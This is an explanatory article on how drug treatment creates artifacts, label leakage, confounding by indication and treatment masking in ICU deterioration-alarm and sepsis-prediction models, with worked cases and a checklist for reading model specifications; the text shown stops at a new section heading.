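# Medication artifacts and confounders in ICU machine-learning models

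## ICU alarm models and the treatment records they learn from

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors, pumps, laboratories and nurses generate a detailed electronic record of each patient. Researchers use these records to train machine-learning models that estimate every few minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate. A model raises an alert when its estimate passes a set level.

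These records describe patients under treatment, which makes them harder to learn from. A drug can maintain a blood pressure that would otherwise have fallen. Doctors choose drugs according to what they already suspect, so the prescriptions in the data reflect those suspicions. For some conditions, the drug is part of the definition of the event the model has to predict. A *medication artifact* is a pattern in the record that comes from ordering, giving or charting a drug rather than from the course of the disease. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the data a model receives and the patient's outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. Either can make an alarm look accurate on old records and then fail at the bedside.

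### What an ICU records

Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and other vital signs almost continuously, but archives keep only part of this data. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes an archive that stores these measurements as five-minute medians, which no one had checked. Nurses separately entered vital signs on a flowsheet, usually hourly, and verified them. Laboratory results are sparser because someone has to decide to draw blood. Free-text notes range from radiology reports to discharge summaries. Discharge summaries cover the whole stay, so they come too late to be used for an alarm during it.

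*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) separates three records of a drug: the doctor's order; the administration, which a nurse confirms by scanning barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine; and the infusion, with its start, end, rate and amount. Pollard and colleagues caution that an order in their database doesn't guarantee that the patient received the drug, although staff usually carry orders out. Only 152 of their 208 hospitals have any infusion data. If a researcher assumes that an empty infusion table means a patient received no norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that staff infuse to raise blood pressure), they will be wrong about every patient who received it in the other 56 hospitals.

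A charted item can also have two times, one for when the measurement applied and a later one for when staff validated it. A live alarm at 14:00 cannot use an entry that a nurse makes at 14:30, but a researcher working from the archive can easily include that entry in the model's 14:00 inputs by mistake.

Much of the research relies on a few public collections. MIMIC-IV comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Its 2023 description covers 2008 to 2019, and version 3.0 held 94,458 ICU stays, according to *M3*, a paper on conversational access to clinical data. The eICU database holds 200,859 stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland and has almost 34,000 admissions from 2008 to 2016, with most vital signs at two-minute intervals. Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, prepared a successor with 55,858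 admissions.

### Threshold alarms and learned alarms

A conventional ICU alarm is a *threshold alarm*, which sounds when one vital sign leaves a preset range. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* reports an average of 152.5 monitor alarms per bed per day in one ICU. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of such alarms are technically false or require no action, which leads staff to stop responding to them.

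A *learned alarm* sounds when a machine-learning model's risk score passes a threshold. The score can combine dozens of measurements and their history. In the Bern data, Hüser and colleagues compared a learned alarm for respiratory failure with one triggered by a fixed limit on the ratio of blood oxygen saturation to inspired oxygen. On days without respiratory failure, the learned alarm produced two-thirds fewer false alarms.

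Treatment affects both threshold alarms and learned alarms. If norepinephrine keeps a patient's blood pressure above the monitor's limit, a threshold alarm doesn't sound, but the nurse knows the limit and can see the pump. A learned alarm uses a rule derived from thousands of earlier patients and the habits of the staff who treated them, and nobody at the bedside can see that rule on a screen.

### Training an alarm, step by step

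The circulatory alarm circEWS is a good example. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues built it on the Bern records and described it in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019). The peer-reviewed version, *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (2020), appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

The team first had to choose a *label*, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. They counted a patient as being in circulatory failure when blood lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) was at least 2 mmol/L and either mean arterial pressure was 65 mmHg or lower or the patient was receiving vasopressors or inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat). *Time zero*, when the event is counted as beginning, was the first moment that both parts of this definition were met. This gave 45,886 episodes in 11,046 patients. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues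 (2024) point out in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that labels from electronic records are generally proxies for real-world outcomes, as this one is for the illness.

Next the team divided each stay into five-minute steps. The *inputs* at each step were the recorded items available up to then, and the prediction window was the following eight hours. A step was positive if circulatory failure began within that window and negative otherwise. The team excluded steps at which the patient was already in failure or there was too little data to judge. That left 15 million steps, 3.1% of them positive. Other choices are possible. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) used public Bern data with a 12-hour window and slightly different cut-offs, and 4.3% of its training steps were positive.

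Tablets and injections are not given at a continuous rate, so Hyland and colleagues converted them into an effective continuous rate over the drug's estimated duration of action. The model therefore receives estimated rates instead of measured ones. Yèche and colleagues filled gaps elsewhere in the data by carrying the last known value forward.

Next, the software fits the model, adjusting it until its scores separate positive from negative steps as well as possible. For circEWS, the best method was an ensemble of decision trees, built one after another so that each new tree reduces the errors of the earlier ones. Developers then test the model on patients who were not used to train it. Yèche and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of patients to training, 15% to validation (for tuning the model) and 15% to testing. They say that a split by date would have been more clinically relevant, but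 anonymisation had removed the admission dates. A random split puts patients from the same years, treated under the same prescribing habits, in both the training and test sets, so a model that depends on those habits will still do well in testing.

The last step turns a score into an alarm. The circEWS team set the threshold to catch 90% of episodes, and they silenced the system for 30 minutes after each alarm. The silence lasts four hours for the Bern respiratory alarm and eight hours for the kidney-injury alarm in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*.

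### Measuring performance

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and 30 of them precede a real event. The counts below are invented, but their proportions are close to those of circEWS.

| | Event follows | No event follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| No alarm | 3 | 907 | 910 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real events for which the alarm fires. If it fires for 27 of 30 events, sensitivity is 90%. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of alarms that a real event follows. If a real event follows 27 of 90 alarms, precision is 30%. Lowering the alarm threshold generally raises sensitivity and reduces precision. When circEWS caught 90% of episodes, its precision was 29.6%, which Hyland and colleagues equated to about one false warning per patient per day.

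The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. It does not depend on a threshold, and random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. For an alarm that scores patients repeatedly, the comparison is between time steps instead of whole patients.

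A model can have a high AUROC and still be of little use. Hyland and colleagues built a simple baseline, a decision tree that used only the latest blood pressure, lactate and vasopressor or inotrope dose, the same variables that define the label. It reached an AUROC of 0.883, against 0.940 for the full model. The gap was far wider on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity and is more informative for rare events. There the baseline scored 0.254 and the full model 0.467. A model can therefore reach a fairly high AUROC by tracking how close a patient already is to meeting the definition, which depends partly on drug treatment.

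### One patient on norepinephrine

An invented case helps distinguish some terms that are easy to confuse. At 14:00, a man with pneumonia has a lactate of 2.8 mmol/L and a mean pressure of 68 mmHg, which is falling. He is not in circulatory failure by the circEWS definition. A doctor, worried by the trend, orders norepinephrine at 14:05. A nurse starts the pump at 14:15 but has no time to chart it until 14:40. By 15:00, his mean pressure is 80 mmHg and his lactate is 3.4 mmol/L.

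For 25 minutes, the live record shows the pressure recovering but no drug that would explain it. Late charting alone causes this medication artifact.

Time zero is 14:15, when the pump starts, because lactate is above 2 and a vasopressor is now running. His blood pressure did not have to fall to 65. This is a *treatment-linked label*, one whose definition or timing depends on a treatment that staff ordered or gave. If the model's inputs include drug orders, it correctly predicts circulatory failure at 14:10, but the doctor decided on the vasopressor five minutes earlier, so she learns nothing new from the prediction. This is *label leakage*, the use of inputs that reveal the label and would not be available, or useful, when a real prediction is needed.

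The severity of his infection is a confounder because it led the doctor to prescribe norepinephrine and also raises his risk of dying. Across many such patients, the drug will be associated with death even if it saves lives. This is *confounding by indication*, the association between a drug and bad outcomes that arises because sicker patients receive the drug. Unlike with leakage, the information may still be usable, since a model that only ranks patients by risk can use the fact that people on norepinephrine are sick. But it would be wrong to conclude that stopping the drug would make him safer.

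*Treatment masking* occurs when a drug makes a reading look normal, or prevents an outcome, while the underlying illness persists. At 15:00 the patient's blood pressure looks normal, but his rising lactate shows that he is still ill.

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails when care or patients change. Suppose the training hospital reserves norepinephrine for the very sick, while another hospital routinely gives small doses after surgery. A model that has learned to associate norepinephrine with danger will then raise alarms for patients at the second hospital who are recovering well. Hüser and colleagues found a similar problem when they added drug inputs to their respiratory-failure model, which improved it only slightly in Bern and made it perform poorly on records from Amsterdam. Based on their analysis, they hypothesise that the cause was differences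 in how the two centres used loop diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid), heparin (which prevents clotting) and the sedative propofol. This does not explain why ventilator settings, which also depend on local policy, did not harm performance in the same way.

### Four places where a drug can enter

Treatment decisions can affect the label a model learns to predict. The definition of circulatory failure includes vasopressors because otherwise a patient would seem cured as soon as the drug worked. But this makes the event depend on when a doctor chooses to treat. Common sepsis labels also depend on treatment decisions because they rely partly on antibiotic orders. Hyland and colleagues found a related problem in neurological and neurosurgical patients, for whom doctors often set high blood-pressure targets to protect the brain. Lactate in these patients can rise for local reasons,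 so they can meet the definition without being in circulatory shock. The team could not identify these cases from the records. Precision was 8.1% in neurosurgical patients, compared with 30.0% in everyone else.

Drugs are also inputs to these models. Dobutamine, milrinone, levosimendan and theophylline, which all act on the heart or circulation, shared places six to nine in the circEWS ranking of variables. When the researchers removed the top 20 variables one at a time, only the loss of lactate noticeably hurt performance, which they attributed to redundancy. Deleting a drug column therefore does not show that a model has stopped using the treatment, because other columns may carry the same information. How often staff measure something could be part of that information. *A Clinician's Guide to Understanding Bias in Critical Clinical Prediction Models*, by Matos, Gallifant and colleagues,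 describes an experiment in a university hospital's ICU in which more frequent measurement considerably raised two standard severity scores without a matching rise in deaths.

The third place is the measured physiology, such as the pressure of 80 at 15:00. The drug changes the reading itself, so its effect reaches the model even if the drug table is empty.

Finally, treatment affects the recorded outcome. When staff act in time to prevent an event, the record shows no event. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation counts an alarm before such a rescue as false, and they expect precision in practice to be higher than their estimate. That is plausible, but retrospective records of this kind cannot show how much higher. The same rescues also enter the training data as negative examples, from which a model can learn that patients with those warning signs usually do well, which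 is true only as long as someone treats them. The label also depends on which treatment staff choose. For the man with pneumonia, norepinephrine creates an event under the circEWS label, whereas enough intravenous fluid to hold his pressure above 65 could have prevented one.

Two opposite errors follow. An alarm may repeat what staff already suspect, because the label or the inputs include their decisions. Doctors are often right, so such an alarm scores well on sensitivity and AUROC in testing. An alarm may also stay silent because the patient is under treatment, either when the drug has normalised the readings or when the model has learned from the training data that such patients come to no harm. Standard metrics can miss this error because they count silence as correct for any treated patient who never meets the label's criteria, however ill he was.

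A single model can make both errors. If it receives drug orders and blood pressure but no infusion rates or fresh lactate results, it could sound an alarm for the man with pneumonia at 14:10 because of the doctor's order, then stop by 15:00 because his blood pressure is 80.

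## Finding treatment decisions in the labels and inputs

A model's specification states what the model predicts, for which patients and at what times, and which recorded items it uses. It is usually in the methods section and supplement of a published study, and should be in the vendor's technical documentation for a commercial product. A hospital team can read the specification without patient data or software and find most of the places where staff decisions enter the model. The label is the first item to check, because developers fit the model to it and calculate every performance figure against it.

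### The Sepsis-3 label

Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition from an international task force, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. No column in a hospital database records this condition, so *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) evaluated clinical criteria that could stand in for it. Researchers have since turned such criteria into a computable label that combines evidence that staff suspected an infection with a rise in an organ failure score.

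Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, describe one version of the sepsis definition for ICU patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. To identify suspected infection, software searches the record for a blood culture and an antibiotic. If staff took the culture first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. If they gave the antibiotic first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The time of the earlier event is recorded as the time of suspected infection. The patient must also receive at least two antibiotic doses within 96 hours, which rules out one-off preventive doses.

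The second part uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The total has to rise by at least two points in a window around the suspected infection. In the team's main analysis, the window ran from 24 hours before to 12 hours after.

SOFA may look like a measure of physiology, and for the liver and blood clotting it is one. Most of its circulatory part is a list of drug doses:

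| Points | Criterion (doses in µg/kg/min, for at least one hour) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mean arterial pressure 70 mmHg or above, none of the drugs below |
| 1 | Mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg |
| 2 | Dopamine up to 5, or any dose of dobutamine |
| 3 | Dopamine above 5, or norepinephrine or epinephrine up to 0.1 |
| 4 | Dopamine above 15, or norepinephrine or epinephrine above 0.1 |

The study protocol *Innate Immune Response After Cardiac Arrest (INNATUS)* includes this scale and adds two levels for higher doses. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that an hour of norepinephrine at well below 0.1 scores 3 points. A patient with 0 or 1 point therefore jumps to 3 when a nurse starts the drug, which is enough to satisfy the organ-failure half of the label. Three staff actions (a culture, a course of antibiotics and a vasopressor) are enough for a patient to be labeled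 septic in the data.

Similarly, the two highest levels of the respiratory part require mechanical ventilation as well as poor oxygenation, so a patient with an oxygenation ratio of 150 scores 3 points on a ventilator and 2 without one.

The recent revision of the score, published in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts more treatments than the original in order to include contemporary organ support. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) lists the additions, which include more vasopressors, high-flow nasal oxygen, dialysis and treatment for delirium. The revision partly allows for patients who cannot have a treatment. For example, being eligible for dialysis counts if dialysis is unavailable. Lobo and colleagues expect the change to affect research that relies on Sepsis-3,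 and advise calculating both scores for a time. A hospital that tests an older model against the new score is testing it on a somewhat different event.

### Patients the sepsis label misses

If nobody suspects a patient's infection, staff take no culture and give no antibiotic. She then never meets the suspected-infection criterion for the sepsis label, however many organs fail, so her label is a false negative. The evaluation counts any alarm a model raises for her as a false alarm, and if her record is in the training set, the model learns from it as an example of a patient without sepsis.

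Unlike an untreated patient, a patient treated late does get the positive label, but the labeled onset may shift later. Time steps that precede this onset by more than the prediction window count as negative, even though the patient may already be ill.

The organ-failure half can miss patients too. Only the revised score counts vasopressin, so under the original, a patient whose blood pressure stays at 72 on vasopressin alone gets no circulatory points. Missing tests can also lower the score. *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis*, a study of ICU records, added nothing to the total when a SOFA component was missing, so a patient whose bilirubin nobody measured would get the same liver score as one with a healthy liver.

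The label can also include patients without sepsis. Cohen and colleagues left out the cardiothoracic surgical ICU because routine organ support there was likely to create false positives, and they left out elective surgical patients because many receive long courses of preventive antibiotics. These exclusions are sensible for a study, but a hospital that runs the resulting model in its cardiac surgery unit is using it on a group of patients the developers never tested it on.

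"Sepsis-3" in a specification doesn't settle what the label is, because research teams vary the recipe:

- *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the time of the antibiotic order, and accepts organ failure from 48 hours before to 24 hours after the suspected infection.
- *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments, requires a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A patient whose doctors stop treatment on day two does not meet that rule.
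- *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, which uses intensive care data, had no microbiology records and adjusted the definition, at a possible cost in specificity.

Labels vary more outside Sepsis-3. The systematic review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* lists studies whose labels combine abnormal vital signs, a blood culture, antibiotics at some point in the stay and diagnosis codes. In *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics*, the target is the attending physician's decision to start antibiotics, which the model predicts four hours ahead from three routinely monitored measurements. The inputs include no drugs, but the model still learns to predict a doctor's treatment decision.

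### Three candidates for time zero

Sepsis-3 does not define when sepsis begins. Cohen and colleagues found three definitions of onset in use: when the SOFA score has risen by two points, when infection is suspected, and whichever comes first. They trained three kinds of model on each. The number of ICU admissions with sepsis in MIMIC-III ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the definition.

The best model, an ensemble of decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.832 with the organ-failure time, 0.869 with the suspicion time and 0.829 with the earlier of the two. The weakest model with the suspicion time (0.844) scored higher than the best model with the earlier time (0.829), so anyone comparing those two figures from separate papers would probably pick the wrong model.

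Much of that gap comes from patient selection. The team excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering the ICU, so each choice of time zero removes a different group of patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions for every time zero, the best model's suspicion-time AUROC fell to 0.851. A neural network's fell from 0.856 to 0.805, close to its 0.793 with the earlier-event time. The suspicion time is therefore not necessarily as much easier to predict as the gap suggests. A sepsis AUROC is hard to interpret unless the specification gives both the time zero and the exclusions.

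All three times may be later than doctors would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three US medical centres, using written vignettes of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Cohen and colleagues trained their main models to look six hours ahead. Even an alarm that came the full six hours ahead would be about an hour later than the average clinician in the survey would have started antibiotics.

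The seven hours may overstate how early clinicians act in practice, because there were only eight cases and reading a vignette is easier than noticing the same signs among a dozen other patients. But records of real care also suggest that clinicians act early. In a single-centre evaluation, signs of treatment preceded the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

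### Circulatory failure and septic shock

The circEWS label requires a raised lactate plus either low blood pressure or a circulatory drug. If nobody starts norepinephrine and the pressure falls to 65 mmHg, the event still counts, but later than if a doctor had started the drug promptly. The label misses patients who receive no circulatory drug and whose pressure stays at 67 or 68 while their lactate climbs. It may also miss patients whose lactate nobody measures, because developers may exclude them or carry forward an earlier normal result, depending on how they fill gaps in the data.

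The definition of septic shock depends partly on a treatment decision. *The Effect of the Intelligent Sepsis Management System on Outcomes*, an emergency-department study, gives the clinical definition: the patient needs a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above and has a lactate above 2 mmol/L, without a shortage of circulating fluid. A doctor can judge whether a patient needs a vasopressor, but a database can usually show only that he received one. If software treats "needs" as "received", it will not label a patient as having septic shock if he dies with a mean pressure of 50 mmHg before anyone starts a vasopressor.

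### Respiratory failure and ventilation

The labels in the Bern respiratory system depend on treatment to very different degrees. Hüser and colleagues defined respiratory failure as a P/F ratio below 200 mmHg, where P is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and F is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Dividing by F adjusts for extra oxygen, and a patient can meet the definition without being intubated.

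The false negatives here are more likely to be treated patients than neglected ones. Higher ventilator pressures can improve oxygenation, so a patient counts as stable if the ventilator keeps their ratio at 210. There is also a measurement problem. Blood samples are intermittent, so the team used a model to estimate oxygen pressure from the monitor's saturation reading. The curve linking the two flattens near full saturation, where a large fall in oxygen pressure barely changes the reading. The estimate is therefore least informative for patients whose saturation is kept near 100% by extra oxygen.

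Two other labels in the system record treatment decisions. A time step is positive for ventilation onset if the patient is not on a ventilator but will be within 24 hours, as inferred by the software from ventilator data. A patient who needs a ventilator but declines it, or who dies before staff can intubate, is labeled negative. The label for failed extubation (removal of the breathing tube) is positive if staff put the tube back within 48 hours, as they did after 11.1% of 23,861 extubations. A patient who struggles for two days on a mask, or whom staff reintubate at hour 50, counts as a success.

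### The start of catecholamines

Some developers deliberately choose a treatment as the target. In *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025) predicted when ICU staff would start one of seven vasoactive drugs, which they group as catecholamine therapy. They argue that a fixed blood pressure limit ignores differences between patients and that the decision to escalate treatment is more useful to predict. In MIMIC-III, staff often started these drugs while blood pressure was still above 65 mmHg.

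Every 15 minutes, the model received a summary of the previous two hours of blood pressure, together with the patient's characteristics and current treatments. A window was labeled positive if a drug started in the next 15 minutes. The AUROC was 0.822, against 0.686 for a baseline that used only the last pressure reading. Only 0.18% of the 7.26 million windows were positive, and at a sensitivity of about 80%, only 4 in 1,000 alarms were followed by a drug start within 15 minutes. This figure is low partly because an alarm half an hour before the drug counts as false.

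This label has no fallback for low blood pressure that goes untreated. If a patient's pressure is 52 mmHg for an hour while the staff are busy with another patient's cardiac arrest, every window in that hour is negative except the last one, when someone starts the infusion. If nobody starts it, every window is negative. Patients already on a catecholamine who need far more of it are also labeled negative, because the team did not count dose changes as new starts. Koebe and colleagues leave escalation of ongoing therapy to future work.

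A doctor can learn from the model when clinicians in one Boston hospital tended to start these drugs, but not whether they started them at the right time, because the label contains no information about that.

### Drug orders, test orders and measurement frequency

Drug orders are the easiest treatment inputs to find in a specification. Their effect on a model is harder to guess because it depends on which patients the developers included. In *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 579 patients in MIMIC-IV whose bowel had stopped moving. They excluded patients who already had sepsis soon after admission and predicted who would develop it later. None of the 226 patients who later developed sepsis had received early antibiotics, compared with 13 of the 353 other patients. One patient in the sepsis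 group and 16 in the other group had received early vasopressors.

In these figures, antibiotics seem to protect people from sepsis. Song and colleagues attribute this to their study design. Early antibiotics are part of the Sepsis-3 label, so a treated patient who also has an early culture and early organ failure is labeled an early sepsis case and excluded. Most of the treated patients who remain did not have sepsis, so a model with an antibiotics column could learn to associate treatment with a low risk of sepsis. The team left treatments out of their main model and added them only in a separate analysis. Their paper gives the exclusion period as 12 hours in one place and 24 in another, so it is unclear exactly which patients they excluded.

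Test orders are also a sign of clinical suspicion, because a doctor who orders a lactate and a blood culture is usually worried, whatever the results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* counts orders for antibiotics, lactate and cultures as signs that clinicians have recognised sepsis. In a specification, the same information may appear in less obvious forms, such as "time since last lactate", "number of results in 24 hours" or a flag for a missing value.

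Staff also measure more often when they are concerned. In Koebe and colleagues' data, two-hour windows before a catecholamine start had a median of three pressure readings, compared with two in other windows. The number of readings was not one of the model's 37 inputs, but it could still have some influence through the measures of spread and trend calculated from those readings. The team also dropped any window with fewer than two readings, so patients who were rarely measured contributed less to the training data.

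### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing, and finalise them after the patient has left. An archive attaches the codes to the whole admission. If a researcher adds them to a model's inputs, the model can use a diagnosis on day one that the patient received on day nine.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, which covers emergency-department as well as ICU patients. Three standard methods reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record.

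The codes behind these scores explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status also ranked near the top in the other two models. Both record treatment decisions that staff often make because they expect the patient to die. More surprisingly, superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors document such minor problems when a patient is stable enough for them to matter.

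The team then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data to see how common the practice is. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used codes from that admission as inputs, although the documentation of both MIMIC databases warns against it. The review doesn't show how much the codes improved each of those 37 models. It also doesn't cover private hospital data, where the team suspects the problem is at least as common but could not check.

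A "present on admission" flag on a diagnosis does not solve the problem, because coders add the flag after assigning the code. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, and so is a problem list that doctors keep during the stay, if each entry is timestamped.

### Which clock the record uses

A record can hold four times for a drug: when a doctor ordered it, when the patient received it, when a nurse charted it and when the database stored the entry. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers use only the storage time to decide which data would have been available to a model. A test on old records then gives the model the same data a live system would have had at the time of the prediction. The other times still help show what happened to the patient.

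Some records do not time treatment precisely enough for this kind of analysis. In MIMIC-III, a prescription from before the ICU stay has a date but no hour. Cohen and colleagues therefore could not place the onset of sepsis precisely in patients who had antibiotics before they entered the ICU, and excluded them. This removes a large group, since many people with sepsis start treatment in the emergency department.

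Single injections and continuous infusions need separate checks. SOFA counts blood pressure drugs only if they run for at least an hour, so a patient treated with repeated boluses (doses injected all at once) may get no points for them, even though they affect the pressure readings. If a model's drug data come only from the infusion table, its inputs will include the recovery in pressure but not the boluses.

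The one-hour rule also means that a label can depend on later events. When the pump starts, nobody knows whether it will run for an hour. Similarly, nobody knows at the first antibiotic dose whether a second will follow within 96 hours or whether treatment will last four days. Developers may use later information to decide whether a past patient had the event, but not as a model input or to choose which patients the model scores, because a live system won't have it.

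### Time bins

Developers often simplify a record by cutting it into equal time bins and summarising each one. This can mix a treatment with the condition that led to it. In an invented example, a bin runs from 12:00 to 16:00. The patient's mean pressure is 58 at 12:30, a nurse starts norepinephrine at 13:00, and the next readings are 72, 77 and 77. The average for the bin is 71, so the data show a patient receiving norepinephrine at a pressure of 71, although the drug was started after a reading of 58. If an alarm model uses this average as its input for 12:00, the input includes the effect of a drug that the patient has not yet had.

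Models that recommend sepsis treatments have had this problem for years. They use reinforcement learning, in which software uses sequences of patient states, treatments and outcomes to learn which treatment to choose next. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports that most of these studies use four-hour steps, despite concerns that such coarse steps distort how patients change and lead to worse treatment policies. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours to see how much step size matters in practice.

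*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, concludes that common ways of binning records into fixed time steps can make the training data fundamentally mismatched with the setting where the model will work. Staff act at irregular intervals, and a model trained on a fixed schedule adapts poorly to them. Standard tests on old records don't reveal this weakness if the researchers binned the test data in the same way. The trial concerned models that choose treatments, so its results don't transfer directly to alarms, but the warning about testing still applies because an alarm's test data usually go through the same processing as its training data.

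### One antibiotic order, by the clock

A single order can enter a model twice, as in the case of an invented patient on her fourth day in the ICU after a road accident. She has no circulatory SOFA points, and nobody has noticed yet that her central line is infected.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Temperature 38.6 °C, heart rate 115, mean pressure 76 mmHg |
| 09:20 | A doctor suspects the line and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic |
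| 09:50 | A nurse draws the culture |
| 10:30 | The nurse gives the first antibiotic dose; more doses follow |
| 13:00 | Mean pressure is 66; the nurse starts norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min, which runs all afternoon |

The culture and the antibiotic are 40 minutes apart, so they count as suspected infection. Norepinephrine raises the patient's circulatory score from 0 to 3. She therefore has sepsis by the Sepsis-3 label.

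Suppose that a model has active antibiotic orders among its inputs and raises an alarm at 09:30, mainly because of a new order. If time zero is the rise in SOFA at 13:00, the alarm counts as three and a half hours early. If time zero is the culture at 09:50, it still counts as 20 minutes early. The alarm is too late to count only if the specification dates suspicion from the order, at 09:20. In all three cases, the doctor already suspected infection before the alarm. The order is an input to the model at 09:30, and the dose that follows from it is a condition for the label.

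With a suspicion-based time zero, slow care makes an alarm look earlier. Suppose instead that the doctor is busy and orders nothing until 15:00, and the nurse draws the culture at 15:20. A second model, which uses only vital signs, raises an alarm at 12:00. This alarm comes three hours and 20 minutes before the culture, but on the original schedule it would have come more than two hours after time zero.

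If nobody orders a culture or an antibiotic at all, she never gets the label, and the 12:00 alarm counts as false.

### The case for keeping treatment inputs

Developers need not remove every drug from a model, because doses can help show how sick a patient is. If two patients have a mean pressure of 70, but one is on no drugs and the other is on a high dose of norepinephrine, any ICU nurse would worry more about the second. A model without the dose receives the same pressure for both. Koebe and colleagues found that ongoing treatments, such as sedatives and electrolytes, were among the strongest predictors of starting catecholamines, along with recent pressures and their trend.

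Drug inputs help more on some tasks than others. For respiratory failure, Hüser and colleagues gained little from them. Their drug-free model reached a precision of 38% at 80% sensitivity in Amsterdam, and retraining on Amsterdam data did not improve on that. Drug inputs mattered more for extubation failure, where removing them lowered the area under the precision-recall curve in Bern from 0.535 to 0.49. But the model that included them did badly in Amsterdam, and sedatives and vasopressors caused the most severe losses. A hospital that trains and uses a model on its own patients might reasonably accept that risk if it watches for changes in its prescribing, but a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has less reason to.

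It also helps to separate continuing treatments from new decisions. A norepinephrine infusion that has run since yesterday shows how much support the patient needs now. An antibiotic order from ten minutes ago mostly reflects what the doctor thinks, and if antibiotics are part of the label, using the order as an input gives the model part of the label.

The distinction is not perfect. Under the circEWS definition, a patient on norepinephrine with a lactate of 1.8 needs only a slightly higher lactate to be in circulatory failure. The dose indicates how ill he is, but it also meets half of the definition. Developers should test the effect of deleting or re-timing such an input before deciding whether to do so.

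### A checklist for reading a specification

1. Write the label out as a rule and mark everything in it that a member of staff has to do, such as order, draw, give, start or intubate.
2. For each marked action, work out what happens to the label of a sick patient if nobody does it, and if someone does it six hours late.
3. Find time zero. For sepsis, check whether it is the order, the dose, the culture or the rise in SOFA, and which version of SOFA the developers used.
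4. Compare the exclusions with the patients in your unit. Look especially for cardiac surgery, elective surgery, antibiotics before the ICU and events in the first hours.
5. Look for conditions that only later events can settle, such as four days of antibiotics. Make sure that they play no part in the inputs or in choosing which patients the live model scores.
6. Mark every input that also appears in the label or leads directly to it, including antibiotic orders, culture orders and vasopressor starts.
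7. Search the input list for traces of staff concern, such as counts of tests, time since the last result and flags for missing values.
8. Reject diagnosis codes from the current admission unless each one has a time that shows it was available when the model made its prediction.
9. Ask which timestamp decides when an input becomes available. It should be the time at which the database stored the entry.
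10. Check that the drug data include boluses as well as infusions, and that an empty infusion table does not count as "no drug".
11. Find the width of the time bins, and check that no summary includes readings or treatments from after the moment of prediction.
12. If the document leaves any of this open, ask the developers for what Ramadan and colleagues call a variable availability statement, which gives the source and timing of each type of input.

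## Finding where treatment makes a sick patient look safe

A specification shows where treatment decisions enter the label and the inputs, but not how treatment has changed the recorded readings and outcomes. Changes to either can cause treatment masking.

### Drugs that change the readings

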